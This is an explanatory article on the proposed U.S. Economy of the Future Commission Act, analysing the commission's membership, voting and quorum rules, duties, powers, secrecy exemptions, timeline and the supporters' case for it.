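# The Economy of the Future Commission Act: the Warner–Rounds proposal for a commission on AI, jobs and taxes

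## The bill, its sponsors and its path through Congress

The Economy of the Future Commission Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would create a temporary commission on the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced it as S. 4046 on March 11, 2026, with Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, both from California, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 8345, in the House on April 16. Neither bill appears to have left committee, and both will lapse unless enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

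The U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026) would create a commission to study "economic changes caused by the adoption of artificial intelligence". Adoption means the use of AI by firms, governments and workers, which can lag well behind what AI systems can do. Party leaders in Congress would pick ten voting members, four of them sitting legislators and six outside experts. Within seven months of the bill becoming law, the commission would publish estimates of federal revenue and of AI's effect on jobs. Within thirteen months, it would recommend laws on AI education, reskilling (training workers for different jobs or for much-changed tasks), unemployment insurance, taxation and the competitiveness of key industries.

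### What a statutory commission is

A statutory commission is a temporary body that Congress creates by passing an act. The act sets the commission's subject, membership, budget and deadlines, and the commission dissolves once it has reported. Congress already has standing committees that hold hearings on AI, but only legislators sit on them, and each committee protects its own jurisdiction. A commission can include members from outside Congress and can study taxes, schools and labor law together.

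The usual argument for creating a commission is that events have moved too fast for existing government institutions. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, gives two precedents: the Aspin–Brown Commission, which reviewed the intelligence agencies after the Cold War, and the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001. Baird wants a similar body for the catastrophic risks of AI, whereas Warner and Rounds propose one on AI, jobs and taxes.

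The commission's recommendations would be advisory. Under S. 4046, its final report would go to twelve congressional committees, six in each chamber, and to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce, Labor and Education. Each secretary would then have 60 days to send the committees an assessment of the report. The bill requires no further action. To become law, a recommendation would have to be introduced in Congress as a new bill, pass both chambers in identical form, and be signed by the president or enacted over a veto. S. 4046 does not include an expedited procedure, a rule Congress has sometimes used to require itself to vote on a proposal by a deadline.

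The act would set up the commission, give it powers to gather information and appropriate $5.25 million for its work. It would not by itself change any worker's benefits or any company's taxes.

The bill's deadlines count from the day it becomes law, which has not happened, so they have no calendar dates yet. If the next Congress passed the same text and the president signed it at the end of June 2027, the job and revenue estimates would be due seven months later, at the end of January 2028. The recommendations would be due thirteen months after the signing, at the end of July 2028, about three months before a presidential election. Any laws that followed would come later.

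### A launch about military AI, a bill about the economy

Warner and Rounds introduced the bill on March 11, during a separate dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On February 27, President Donald Trump had posted about a ban on government use of Anthropic's products. FedScoop, in *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*, traced the ban to a clash between the company and the Pentagon over guardrails against autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued the Defense Department and other agencies on March 9.

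Both senators spoke that Wednesday at a cybersecurity conference in New York, and the dispute influenced their remarks. As Rundle reported in *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban* (2026), Warner called the questions at stake "really fundamental, in certain cases almost existential" and presented the commission as a forum to start addressing them. He compared it to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body that worked on the country's cyber defenses. Rounds discussed whether autonomous weapons are moral and legal.

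The bill contains little about military AI, though a reader who knew it only from those remarks would expect that to be the commission's subject. The commission's listed duties do not include weapons, surveillance or the terms on which the armed forces buy AI. The only duty that mentions the Department of Defense excludes it: the commission would study AI-enabled robotics in government "other than in the Department of Defense". A few provisions relate to security. The Armed Services committees of both chambers are among the twelve that would receive the final report, and one clause covers the handling of classified information. But nothing in the text directs the commission to take up the questions that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the press release the two senators put out the same day is about workers, training and competitiveness.

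### Who is behind it, and why

The mismatch makes more sense given that both sponsors come to AI at least partly through their work on national security. Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Rounds chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee and co-chairs the Senate AI Caucus, an informal group of senators interested in the technology.

Warner and Rounds differ in emphasis in their stated reasons for the bill. In the launch statement from Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (2026), Warner assumes that AI will transform nearly every sector and asks whether the country is prepared. He wants analysis and bipartisan proposals that would help workers gain skills and support people whose jobs AI disrupts. Rounds emphasizes "American dominance in AI", which he treats as a matter of economic and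 national security, and sees a well-equipped workforce as a means to it. Two dozen companies, universities, groups and individual experts, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, endorsed the bill at its launch.

The commission bill is one of several efforts by Warner on AI and work. A November 2025 bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs, and a December 2025 bill would use the tax code to encourage employers to pay for training. Those two bills would impose or change rules directly. The commission bill is more cautious, which may be part of its appeal to Rounds, its Republican cosponsor, though he has not said so.

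In the House, Obernolte's case was that AI will reshape every sector and Congress has a responsibility to prepare. In *Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office, Jacobs describes a steady stream of young constituents who are "absolutely terrified" of losing their jobs to AI and of finding that their degrees have become worthless. Jacobs first wants to know whether those fears are well-founded. Warner assumes large changes and asks about readiness, while Jacobs leaves the size of the changes open. The bill accommodates both views by requiring the commission to estimate the change in employment and state how confident it is in the estimates.

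The House bill was introduced on April 16, according to the official record in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026). However, Obernolte's office said on Tuesday, April 21, that it was introduced "today", and the trade publication MeriTalk repeated the later date.

### From referral to a standstill

When a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to one or more committees with authority over its subject. Most bills go no further. A bill that advances usually gets a hearing, where witnesses testify, and then a markup, where the committee amends the text and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber.

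The Senate referred S. 4046 to one committee, Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The House referred H.R. 8345 to five. Science, Space, and Technology is the lead, while Energy and Commerce, Transportation and Infrastructure, Oversight and Government Reform, and Education and Workforce each consider the parts within their jurisdiction. The Speaker decides how long each of those four may take. Any of the five chairs may want changes or have other priorities.

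The Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees have no formal part in designing the commission, though they would later have to act on its advice. They write the country's tax law and have jurisdiction over unemployment insurance, two of the main subjects on which the commission would have to make recommendations. Their absence is natural, since the bill amends neither tax law nor the unemployment system. The Senate text partly addresses the problem by naming both among the twelve committees that would receive the report and telling party leaders to try to have all twelve represented among the legislators they appoint. Because the commission would include only four legislators, the leaders could do this only by choosing members who sit on several of those committees.

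Few records are available since then. Rounds was the only cosponsor of S. 4046 at its introduction. The Lobby News' *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), a tracking page from May, listed two cosponsors for Obernolte's House bill, both Democrats. One had signed on at the start and the other joined within three weeks. LegiScan's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026) still listed three sponsors in total in June, two Democrats and one Republican. That is a low count for a bill with so many outside endorsers.

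The available records also show no committee work on either bill. In early June, PolicySoup's *S. 4046 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) listed no hearings, committee work or amendments for the Senate bill. The site adds such records only as they become available, so their absence is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the other evidence. In early August, PolicySoup's *H.R. 8345 (119th) Political Perspectives* (2026) still listed the House bill as in committee, with no action after the referral. These trackers do not cover the autumn, so they cannot rule out a later cosponsor or hearing.

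A bill can also become law as part of another bill. Congress often adds small proposals to a large bill that it has to pass, such as the annual defense authorization act, which is how it created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. Rounds chairs an Armed Services subcommittee and would be well placed to try the same for S. 4046, but no such attempt has come to light. The sponsors have until the session ends, but it would be surprising if a bill with this record passed in December.

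### What happens in January 2027

Bills do not carry over from one two-year Congress to the next, so S. 4046 and H.R. 8345 expire when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Anyone who wants the commission will then have to reintroduce the bill, with or without changes, in the 120th Congress, where it will get a new number, committee referral and list of cosponsors.

Most of the people needed to bring the bill back will still be in Congress. Warner won a fourth term on November 3 and expects it to be his last, according to Pope's *Warner wins handily in what he says will be his last term* (2026). Rounds won a third term, according to the Associated Press's *Republican Mike Rounds wins reelection to U.S. Senate from South Dakota* (2026), and Obernolte kept his House seat, according to its *Republican Jay Obernolte wins reelection to U.S. House*. None of the sponsors appears to have said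 whether the bill will return.

Republicans control both the Senate and the House in the 119th Congress, but Democrats won majorities in both in November, as Giella noted in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026), and will take over in January. Under the bill, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would each appoint three of the commission's ten voting members, and the two minority leaders would appoint two each. Republican leaders would therefore have chosen six of the ten had the bill passed in 2026, whereas Democratic leaders will choose six if the next Congress passes the same text and the appointments are made before the 2028 elections can change control of either chamber.

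Even with a Democratic majority, the bill would need Republican support to become law. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, and Democrats will likely hold no more than 56 seats, according to a November 19 letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). With 56 seats, they would need at least four Republican votes, and then a Republican president's signature. The proposal already has Republican sponsors in both chambers, which gives it an advantage in winning that support.

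The bill may have difficulty getting attention, even though AI is high on the incoming majority's agenda. Voters have given the majority reason to focus on AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That answer combines electricity bills, safety and jobs, so it does not show demand for this commission in particular. The plans now in circulation also lean toward safety. In the letter, John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, complains that AI is "removing the first rung" of the career ladder for the young, but the measures the letter proposes for the next majority leader's first day concern outside evaluation of AI systems, cyber and biological risks, and the accountability of AI companies.

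Hickenlooper also suggests a Select Committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer of New York for majority leader, proposes a bipartisan joint committee instead. Either panel would consist of legislators, whereas the commission in S. 4046 would include outside experts among its voting members. The Senate could create a select committee by its own resolution, without the House or the president, so it could be set up much faster than the commission. Outside Congress, the privately run Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce has already started work on some of the same questions. The sponsors of a reintroduced bill would have to explain how their commission would fit alongside these bodies and persuade the new leadership that a study of the economy deserves floor time alongside bills that would regulate AI immediately.

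## How the commission would be chosen, what it would do and when

Anyone who reintroduces the bill in 2027 will probably start from the text of S. 4046. Under that text, party leaders would pick all ten voting members of the commission, only four of whom would be legislators. Some press summaries get this wrong. FedScoop, for instance, reported that the commission would consist of ten members of Congress, who would then pick further members.

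### Who would sit on it

The Senate majority leader and the Speaker would each choose three members, and the minority leaders would each choose two. Each leader would have to choose "one (and only one)" sitting legislator from their own chamber, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Economy of the Future Commission Act Section-by-Section*. That legislator must belong to one of the twelve committees that would receive the final report. The leaders' other six picks must come from outside Congress.

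Those six must be nationally recognized for expertise, knowledge or experience in AI technology, education, workforce retraining or taxation. Each member needs only one of these fields, so the leaders could choose six AI engineers, and the commission would then have to write tax proposals without a tax expert. Qualifications this loose may be "difficult or impossible to enforce", according to *Designing Congressional Commissions* (Straus, 2022), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress.

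The bill reserves no seat for workers or unions, and it leaves labor economics off the list of fields, even though the commission's first report must estimate changes in employment. A leader could still appoint a union official who runs apprenticeships, or an economist who studies retraining, but no leader has to. Congress has sometimes been stricter. As Straus notes, the law creating the Commission on Long-Term Care required members who would represent family caregivers, the care workforce, employers and insurers, among others. The private commission already studying AI and jobs also plans to include labor, drawing its members from "business, labor, academia, and government," according to the Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*. No union appears on the list of endorsers that Senator Warner's office published with S. 4046.

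The deputy secretaries of Education, Labor, Commerce and the Treasury would sit on the commission without a vote. They could share their departments' knowledge and tell the commission what those departments could realistically administer. The secretaries of the four departments would later write assessments of the final report.

A one-sentence ethics clause bars leaders from appointing anyone with "any personal or financial interest" in the commission's duties. Taken literally, that excludes many of the obvious candidates. The duties cover education, energy, manufacturing and AI research, so an engineer with shares in an AI company has a financial interest in them, and a university president arguably does too. At the launch, Senator Warner's office promised "leading experts from industry", but the leaders would have to read the clause loosely to appoint them. The text does not define an interest,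 require financial disclosure or name anyone to enforce the rule, so each leader would in effect decide how strict to be. A requirement that members disclose their interests and stay out of the relevant votes would be easier to follow and to check.

The leaders would also jointly choose two co-chairs from among the members. One must be a Democrat and the other a Republican, and one must be a senator and the other a representative, so only the four legislators are eligible. If each leader has appointed a legislator from their own party, the co-chairs must be a Democratic senator and a Republican representative, or the reverse. The bill has no fallback if the four leaders cannot agree. The co-chairs would have a lot of control over the work because they would call the meetings, hire the staff, sign subpoenas and request data from agencies.

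### Counting the votes

When one party holds both chambers, as Democrats will from January 2027, its leaders appoint six of the ten voting members and the other party's leaders appoint four. When control is split, each party has one leader with three picks and one with two, so each party appoints five. These party totals predict votes only roughly, because the bill does not require the outside experts to belong to a party, and an expert may not vote as the appointing leader would like.

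The commission would act by a majority of the members "voting and present", which is six votes if all ten members vote. Under one-party control, the majority's six appointees could adopt the final report without the other side's support if all six agreed. Under split control, a five–five tie would defeat it. The House version, H.R. 8345, has a different membership, so the vote count would differ.

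| | Senate bill, one party holds both chambers | Senate bill, split control | House bill, any result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters appointed by each party's leaders | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 | 6 and 6 |
| Votes needed if every voter takes part | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Could one side's appointees win alone? | Yes | No | No |

The table assumes full attendance. The quorum, the minimum attendance needed to do business, is seven "members of the Commission", and the text counts the four nonvoting deputy secretaries as members. If the quorum means seven voting members, a resolution would need at least four votes to pass. If any seven members count, four deputy secretaries and three voting members would make a quorum, and two votes could decide the commission's position. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended that. The Office of Senator Mark Warner says the bill copies the quorum and voting rules from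 the law behind the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which may be why they fit the nonvoting seats badly.

The ambiguity also affects whether a boycott could halt the commission's business. Under one-party control, the larger side has six appointees, one short of a quorum. The other side's four could block all business by staying away if only voting members count toward the quorum. If every member counts, a single deputy secretary could complete it by attending. But in 2027 and 2028 the deputies will belong to a Republican administration and have little reason to help six Democratic appointees outvote four Republican ones.

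After the first 45 days, any vacancy would change the quorum to a majority of the remaining members. If only voting members count, one resignation would leave nine, lower the quorum from seven to five and allow the larger bloc to meet by itself. Adding the word "voting" to the quorum clause would make clear who counts, but a party that expected to lose a vote would still have a reason to stay away.

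These rules also do not fully match the sponsors' emphasis on agreement. The Senate text uses the phrase "consensus legislative recommendations" four times but never defines consensus. The clause on the final report requires only "legislative recommendations". A report passed by six votes to four would therefore seem to comply.

A 2025 draft of the Fiscal Commission Act, which would set up a commission on the federal government's finances, requires a majority that includes at least two members appointed by each party (Office of Representative Huizenga, 2025). Applied to a commission split six to four, that rule would let any three of the four minority appointees block a report. It would give "consensus" a definite meaning but make deadlock more likely. The draft also allows members to file minority views alongside the report. S. 4046 neither provides for dissents nor forbids them.

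### The House version

H.R. 8345 differs from the Warner–Rounds bill in one important way, which Representative Obernolte's office did not mention when it presented the two as companions. H.R. 8345 provides for twelve appointed members, with each of the four leaders picking one legislator and two outside experts. That raises the number of experts from six to eight and gives each party's leaders six picks, whichever party controls either chamber.

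With everyone present, a resolution would need seven votes, including at least one from an appointee of the other side. This comes closer to consensus than the Senate bill does. But Straus observes that Congress has split only a small number of commissions evenly, and that an even split can leave neither side able to act on controversial subjects. Taxation and unemployment benefits are both controversial. The quorum stays at seven, so a few absences could still give one side a majority.

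The remaining differences are small. The House text adds the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee to the committees that would receive the final report, bringing the total to thirteen. It also leaves out the instruction that leaders should try to have every listed committee represented. The nonvoting seats, duties, powers, deadlines and funding are the same in both bills.

Both chambers would have to pass the same text, so they would have to choose between the two memberships. Republicans, soon to be the minority in both chambers, have an obvious reason to insist on the House version, and the bill will need some of their votes in the Senate.

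### Duties, from job training to data centers

Under the bill, the commission would evaluate four areas: government data, research and measurement; workforce development programs; education from kindergarten to university; and the social safety net and other support for workers.

The wording of this duty is muddled. Read literally, it requires the commission to evaluate the effectiveness of AI adoption for those areas, such as how well AI works inside a job-training program. It does not clearly require the commission to evaluate the training programs themselves. The sponsors presumably want both, since a commission that recommends laws on reskilling should know whether reskilling works. A reintroduced bill could easily require both evaluations.

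The commission would also have to develop recommendations on ten further subjects:

- standards and metrics for AI adoption in the federal government, including the training that federal employees need;
- the merits of open-source and open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run themselves, for smaller businesses and for government efficiency;
- a possible national strategy for federal investment in AI research;
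- partnerships that would give universities and small businesses more access to private computing power, models, data and software;
- manufacturing technologies related to AI, including through the Hollings program, which helps manufacturers;
- supply chain and manufacturing problems in emerging technologies that will rely heavily on AI, such as robotics;
- collaboration between government and business on cloud-based laboratories for research that uses AI;
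- changes in transportation safety rules for autonomous vehicles on land, in the air and at sea;
- the demands that the AI industry and its data centers place on energy generation, storage and transmission;
- AI-enabled robots in industry and in government outside the Department of Defense.

Several of these duties are only loosely connected to jobs and taxes. Self-driving truck safety and power line siting each have their own agencies, committees and lobbies, and either could keep a commission busy for a year. The list of duties does not include taxation, which the bill mentions only as one of the fields of expertise and as a required subject of the final report.

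The four areas for evaluation, the five subjects of the final report and the ten additional topics make nineteen in all, though some overlap. The bill does not rank them by priority. Straus mentions the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress told to examine 22 factors in the downturn. Those factors all concerned one event, whereas this bill covers subjects as loosely related as open-weight models and unemployment insurance.

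The commission could divide the work among panels of its members, and two members would be enough to take testimony. A panel's findings would become the commission's only if the full commission approved them. Members would therefore still have to find time to consider all ten subjects, or else cover some of them in a page or two.

### Subpoenas, data and money

The commission could hold hearings, take sworn testimony and issue subpoenas for witnesses and documents. Anyone who defied a subpoena would face the same criminal statutes as someone who defied one from Congress. Straus identified 168 commissions that Congress created by statute between 1989 and 2020, and only twelve had subpoena power.

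Subpoenas would go out "under the signature of the co-chairs", which appears to let either party block them. Congress has used a similar check before to stop commissioners from using subpoenas for political ends. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission could issue a subpoena only if at least one minority-appointed member agreed.

The power could be useful because much of the evidence on AI and work is privately held. Employers know why they stopped hiring for a role, and AI companies have records of how customers use their models. It is harder to predict whether a Democrat and a Republican would agree to demand such records from a large company.

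Federal agencies would have to supply information and statistics at the co-chairs' request, but only "to the extent authorized by law". The qualification matters because federal law tightly restricts access to individual tax returns and census responses, which economists would want in order to study what happens to displaced workers. Straus also notes that laws of this type usually provide no way to enforce requests to agencies. S. 4046 does provide for subpoenas, but the prosecutors who would bring a contempt case work for the executive branch.

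The bill appropriates $5.25 million directly, so the commission would not have to wait for an annual spending bill to start. Over the maximum of about seventeen months, that would be roughly $309,000 a month for staff, consultants, travel and research. Members from outside government could also receive pay for the days they work, up to the daily equivalent of a senior federal salary that was $176,300 a year in 2022. Most commissions do not pay their members, according to Straus. Agencies could lend employees to the commission free of charge, which would let the budget cover more work.

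The commission could sign contracts only to the extent that "appropriation Acts" provide for them in advance, but its $5.25 million would come from its own founding act. If government lawyers decided that the founding act was not an appropriation act, the commission could still hire individual consultants but might have to wait for other legislation before it could pay, for example, an economic modeling firm.

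The commission could accept donated services and property, but not money. Its members and staff could not accept gifts for their service. An AI company could lend computing power or analysts to the commission while it was writing recommendations about the AI industry. The Senate's text does not require the commission to disclose such donations.

### Closed meetings and closed records

S. 4046 exempts the commission from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires advisory committees to announce their meetings, hold them in public and make their papers available. It also exempts the commission from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which allows anyone to request records from federal agencies.

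The exemption from the open-meetings law is legally routine. That law applies to every advisory committee unless the act creating the committee "specifically provides otherwise" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024). The FOIA exemption changes less than it seems to, because FOIA covers executive agencies and the commission would be part of the legislative branch.

The case against such secrecy is that a publicly funded body with subpoena power could draft proposals on taxes and benefits while outsiders had no right to see its evidence or learn which lobbyists it had met and who had donated services to it. The open-meetings law states that Congress and the public "should be kept informed" about the membership, activities and cost of advisory committees.

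Some specialists in public records also object to the wider gap in disclosure rules for the legislative branch. In an April 2026 draft, the FOIA Advisory Committee (2026), a federal panel that recommends improvements to the records law, considered the case for similar rules in the legislative and judicial branches. The draft cites an earlier recommendation, approved unanimously by the committee, on records held by Congress's support offices and agencies. Neither the draft nor the recommendation was specifically about S. 4046, but the bill's commission would fall within the gap that the panel wants Congress to close.

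The usual defense of closed meetings is that people speak more honestly in private. *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions* (Straus and Wolanin 2022) describes a federal commission on athletics whose members felt unable to "talk openly" at hearings. They worried that the press and the public would read their questions as support for or opposition to the policy under review. A study of the same commission found that publicity limited the type and depth of the questions members asked. The four legislators on the AI commission would feel this pressure at least as strongly, because a senator who asks in public how a payroll tax increase would work may have the question used against them in a campaign advertisement.

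This is a good argument for private deliberation, but a much weaker one for withholding donors' names or the data and assumptions behind the job estimates, since releasing those would not inhibit anyone's questions. A commission can also work both in private and in public. Straus and Wolanin recount that the commission on the September 11 attacks interviewed more than 1,200 people and also took public testimony from 160 witnesses over 19 days of hearings. S. 4046 would allow the same approach, because the exemptions permit the commission to work in private but do not require it to. The commission would decide whether to release anything beyond its reports.

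### What the two reports must contain

The interim report must go to the public and has three required parts:

- Initial estimates of the changes in employment due to AI adoption, five and ten years after enactment, for every six-digit NAICS code, along with the commission's level of confidence in them. NAICS is the system that classifies businesses by industry, and six digits is its finest level.
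- Estimates of federal revenue for tax years beginning five and ten years after enactment, with commentary on whether AI adoption is likely to raise or lower revenue.
- A description of high-quality, free resources from which the public can learn about AI and its possible effects on the global economy.

The bill does not prescribe a method for the job estimates or a format for the statement of confidence, and probably no one can forecast usefully at that level of detail. The commission must give a figure for total revenue, but only "commentary" on AI's part in that figure.

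The final report must cover the impact of AI adoption and include legislative recommendations on five subjects: AI education, the reskilling that AI adoption makes necessary, unemployment insurance, taxation, and global competitiveness in key industries such as technology and manufacturing. The bill does not specify where recommendations on the ten extra subjects should appear, though the final report is the natural place.

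These requirements leave out some useful things. The final report does not have to update the job estimates, although the commission would have had six more months to improve them. It also does not have to include the cost of each recommendation or contain draft bills, which Congress has required of some commissions, as Straus notes. A recommendation to "modernize" unemployment insurance would meet the requirements while leaving most of the hard decisions to others. The bill does not expressly require the commission to publish the final report, though it lists "disseminating the report" among the commission's closing activities.

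S. 4046 also has no expedited procedure for considering the commission's recommendations. Under such a procedure, Straus explains, a simple majority of senators can bring a commission's proposals to a final vote, without the usual 60 votes to end debate.

### A worked calendar

Suppose the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, and the commission took all the time allowed. Signing by then would be quick, since nobody has yet reintroduced the bill.

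| Step | Limit in the bill | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders appoint the members | 45 days after enactment | April 15, 2027 |
| First meeting | 60 days after enactment | April 30, 2027 |
| Interim report | 7 months after enactment | October 1, 2027 |
| Final report | 13 months after enactment | April 1, 2028 |
| Secretaries' assessments | 60 days after the final report | May 31, 2028 |
| Commission closes | End of a 120-day period that starts with the final report | July 29, 2028 |

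The job estimates would then be for March 2032 and March 2037. If everyone met the deadlines, the commission would have five months between its first meeting and the interim report. But Straus warns that appointing members, recruiting staff and finding offices can take six months or more from enactment. On this calendar, a six-month setup would end on September 1, leaving the commission one month to estimate employment changes across every industry in the country.

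The bill sets no penalty for leaders who appoint members late, and late appointments would not move the report deadlines, so the commission would have less time to work. Congress could avoid this by counting the deadlines from the first meeting, as it did for the Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission, whose final report was due 15 months after its first meeting. The delivery date would then be less predictable, and because AI changes so fast, the sponsors may prefer a rushed report to a late one. They could also keep the 13-month deadline and move the job estimates from the interim report to the final one.

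A final report on April 1, 2028 would also leave Congress only about nine months, in an election year, to pass any resulting bills before they expired. The commission could use its last 120 days to testify about its recommendations and explain them to the committees. After July 29 it would have no staff, money or legal authority, so legislators who took up a recommendation in the autumn would have to work out the details without its help.

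## The case for a commission before legislation

Even if the bill became law in March 2027, the commission could take until April 2028 to recommend anything, and Congress would then have to pass the resulting bills. Its supporters think the wait is worthwhile. None of them has set out the whole case in one place, but their statements add up to an argument with five premises:

- Nobody knows enough yet about AI's effect on jobs to choose the right laws.
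- The subject crosses too many committees for any one of them to write the response.
- A plan that both parties have agreed on will last longer than one party's plan.
- Legislators who serve on the commission will carry its proposals through Congress.
- Preparing for a crisis works better than improvising in the middle of one.

### Uncertainty about jobs

Josh New of SeedAI, an AI policy group, makes the most direct argument from uncertainty. In the launch statement from Senator Warner's office, New says there are "far more questions than answers" about how AI will reshape the economy, and asks for sober analysis instead of "overconfident or alarmist predictions". Representative Sara Jacobs, who hears from frightened young people, wants to learn "how and when AI will reshape the labor market", according to her office's *Rep. Jacobs, Rep. Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American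 Workers* (2026).

A law based on a wrong guess about AI's effect on jobs could do harm. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the research institute GovAI, reviews six recent bills, including this one. It warns that overreacting to fears of job loss could misallocate resources, while underpreparing could leave workers without the support they need to move into new work. For example, if Congress paid to retrain thousands of clerks as programmers and AI then took over most programming, the money would be wasted.

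But uncertainty is only a reason to wait if waiting will reduce it. The commission would have at most thirteen months and could spend a good part of them setting up. It could collect existing evidence and demand records from employers, but it could not observe effects that had not yet happened. Some policies also depend much less than others on what AI does. The right tax on AI depends heavily on how much labor AI replaces, whereas faster payment of unemployment benefits would help people who lose their jobs for any reason. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a paper published by the think tank Equitable Growth, calls uncertainty "no excuse" for failing to help workers now.

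Warner himself does not sound very uncertain. In *Senator Mark Warner on AI's Risks*, a Big Technology interview from soon after the launch, he put unemployment among recent college graduates at about 9% and predicted that it would reach 30%. Someone who expects that hardly needs a commission to establish whether there is a problem, so Warner's case for the bill has to rest more on the other four premises.

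### Too many committees

Six committees in each chamber divide the commission's subjects among them and would receive its final report. For this reason, Karin Johns of the National Association of Independent Colleges and Universities, which endorsed the bill, expects the commission to produce "multi-jurisdictional" recommendations. Ali Crawford, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the country's workforce programs are also too fragmented for a coordinated response. An earlier House task force on AI drew its 24 members from 20 committees, according to a statement that PYMNTS reported.

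One example is a later Warner bill, the National Workforce Transition Fund Act, which he announced in July 2026. It would suspend bonus depreciation for the contents of AI data centers for five years. This tax break lets a company deduct the cost of equipment at once instead of over several years. According to *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, the revenue would pay for training accounts, tuition and grants to employers that retain or redeploy workers, among other things. The tax committees would have to approve half of this plan, and the education and labor committees the other half.

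Warner's office nevertheless wrote the whole bill without a commission. So the division of Congress into committees hinders passing a combined plan more than writing one. The commission's plan would go back to the same committees, and it would fare better than one senator's bill only if the commissioners had already settled the main trade-offs between taxes and spending in a way the committees' leaders could accept.

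### Agreement between the parties

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI safety rules, calls a bipartisan foundation "essential to building durable AI policy". The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2017) likewise says that commissions' bipartisan character may make their findings more acceptable to Congress and the public. Durability matters for training and benefits because colleges, states and employers have to build programs around the law and will invest less if they expect the next majority to repeal it. Gregory Washington, president of George Mason University, hopes the commission's recommendations will bring "a degree of certainty and stability".

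So far, though, the two parties have mainly agreed to gather information. The section on workers in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, names Rounds as a Republican partner on the commission and Josh Hawley of Missouri as one on measuring AI's effect on jobs. It names no Republican partner for the transition fund, which would take money from data center owners. The commission's members would still have to settle who pays, and the Senate bill would not require the two parties to agree on that, since six appointees of one party's leaders could adopt a report alone.

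A policy with bipartisan origins may not last. Rundle notes that the Trump administration reversed some actions based on the advice of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, Warner's model for the bill.

### Legislators who would carry the proposals

The commission's design relies on this argument, though none of the endorsers' statements in the launch release makes it explicitly. In *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), Warner says the country needs laws to ensure that AI benefits all Americans, and that the commission bill "is designed to develop" them. A senator who has spent a year negotiating the commission's report can introduce a bill and explain to colleagues why the commission rejected the alternatives.

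This would depend on four legislators. The bill reserves no seats for members of Senate Finance or House Ways and Means, the committees that write tax and unemployment law. If none of the four sat on either committee, the recommendations on those subjects would have no advocate there. The four could also vote against the report, or support it and then work on something else.

### Preparing before a crisis

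Chris MacKenzie, a spokesperson for ARI, wants the commission to assemble a "go bag of solutions", meaning solutions prepared before an emergency, according to GovCIO Media's *Lawmakers Eye Coordinated Strategy for AI Workforce Development*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, likewise says that lawmakers must act before advanced AI threatens Americans' economic security. Warner, drawing on years of overseeing the intelligence agencies, argues in a prepared Senate speech that national security failures often come when officials "recognize a threat but fail to act until after a crisis" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*). The speech was for the July package, which includes mandatory testing of advanced AI models, but the reasoning applies equally to jobs.

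MacKenzie holds both that AI's effect on employment is uncertain and that Congress should prepare for it. These views are compatible if the preparations are conditional. For instance, Congress could decide in advance that benefits will last longer if unemployment in an occupation passes a set level. GovAI similarly recommends labor policies that Congress can adjust and scale as the effects appear, and plans for scenarios in which AI drastically transforms the labor market.

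The bill does not require either. The commission could still write its recommendations with triggers, but it could also produce a single forecast and one set of proposals to match, which would be of little use if the forecast turned out wrong. A reintroduced bill could easily require plans for several scenarios, which would make this part of the sponsors' case considerably stronger.

### What the endorsers want

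The launch release lists 24 endorsers.

| Kind of endorser | Names |
|---|---|
| Companies | Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Workday |
| Higher education | George Mason, James Madison, Northern Virginia Community College, University of Virginia, Virginia Tech, William & Mary, National Association of Independent Colleges and Universities |
| Policy and advocacy groups | Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, SeedAI, Special Competitive Studies Project Action Program, Third Way |
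| Workforce and management groups | Jobs for the Future, Partnership for Public Service, Society for Human Resource Management |
| Individual experts | Erik Brynjolfsson (Stanford), Ali Crawford (Center for Security and Emerging Technology), Shalin Jyotishi (New America) |

All six individual colleges on the list are in Virginia, Warner's home state, which makes the list less national than it looks. The release includes no statements from Google, IBM, Meta or William & Mary. The other twenty supporters gave reasons for their support, and these differ a good deal.

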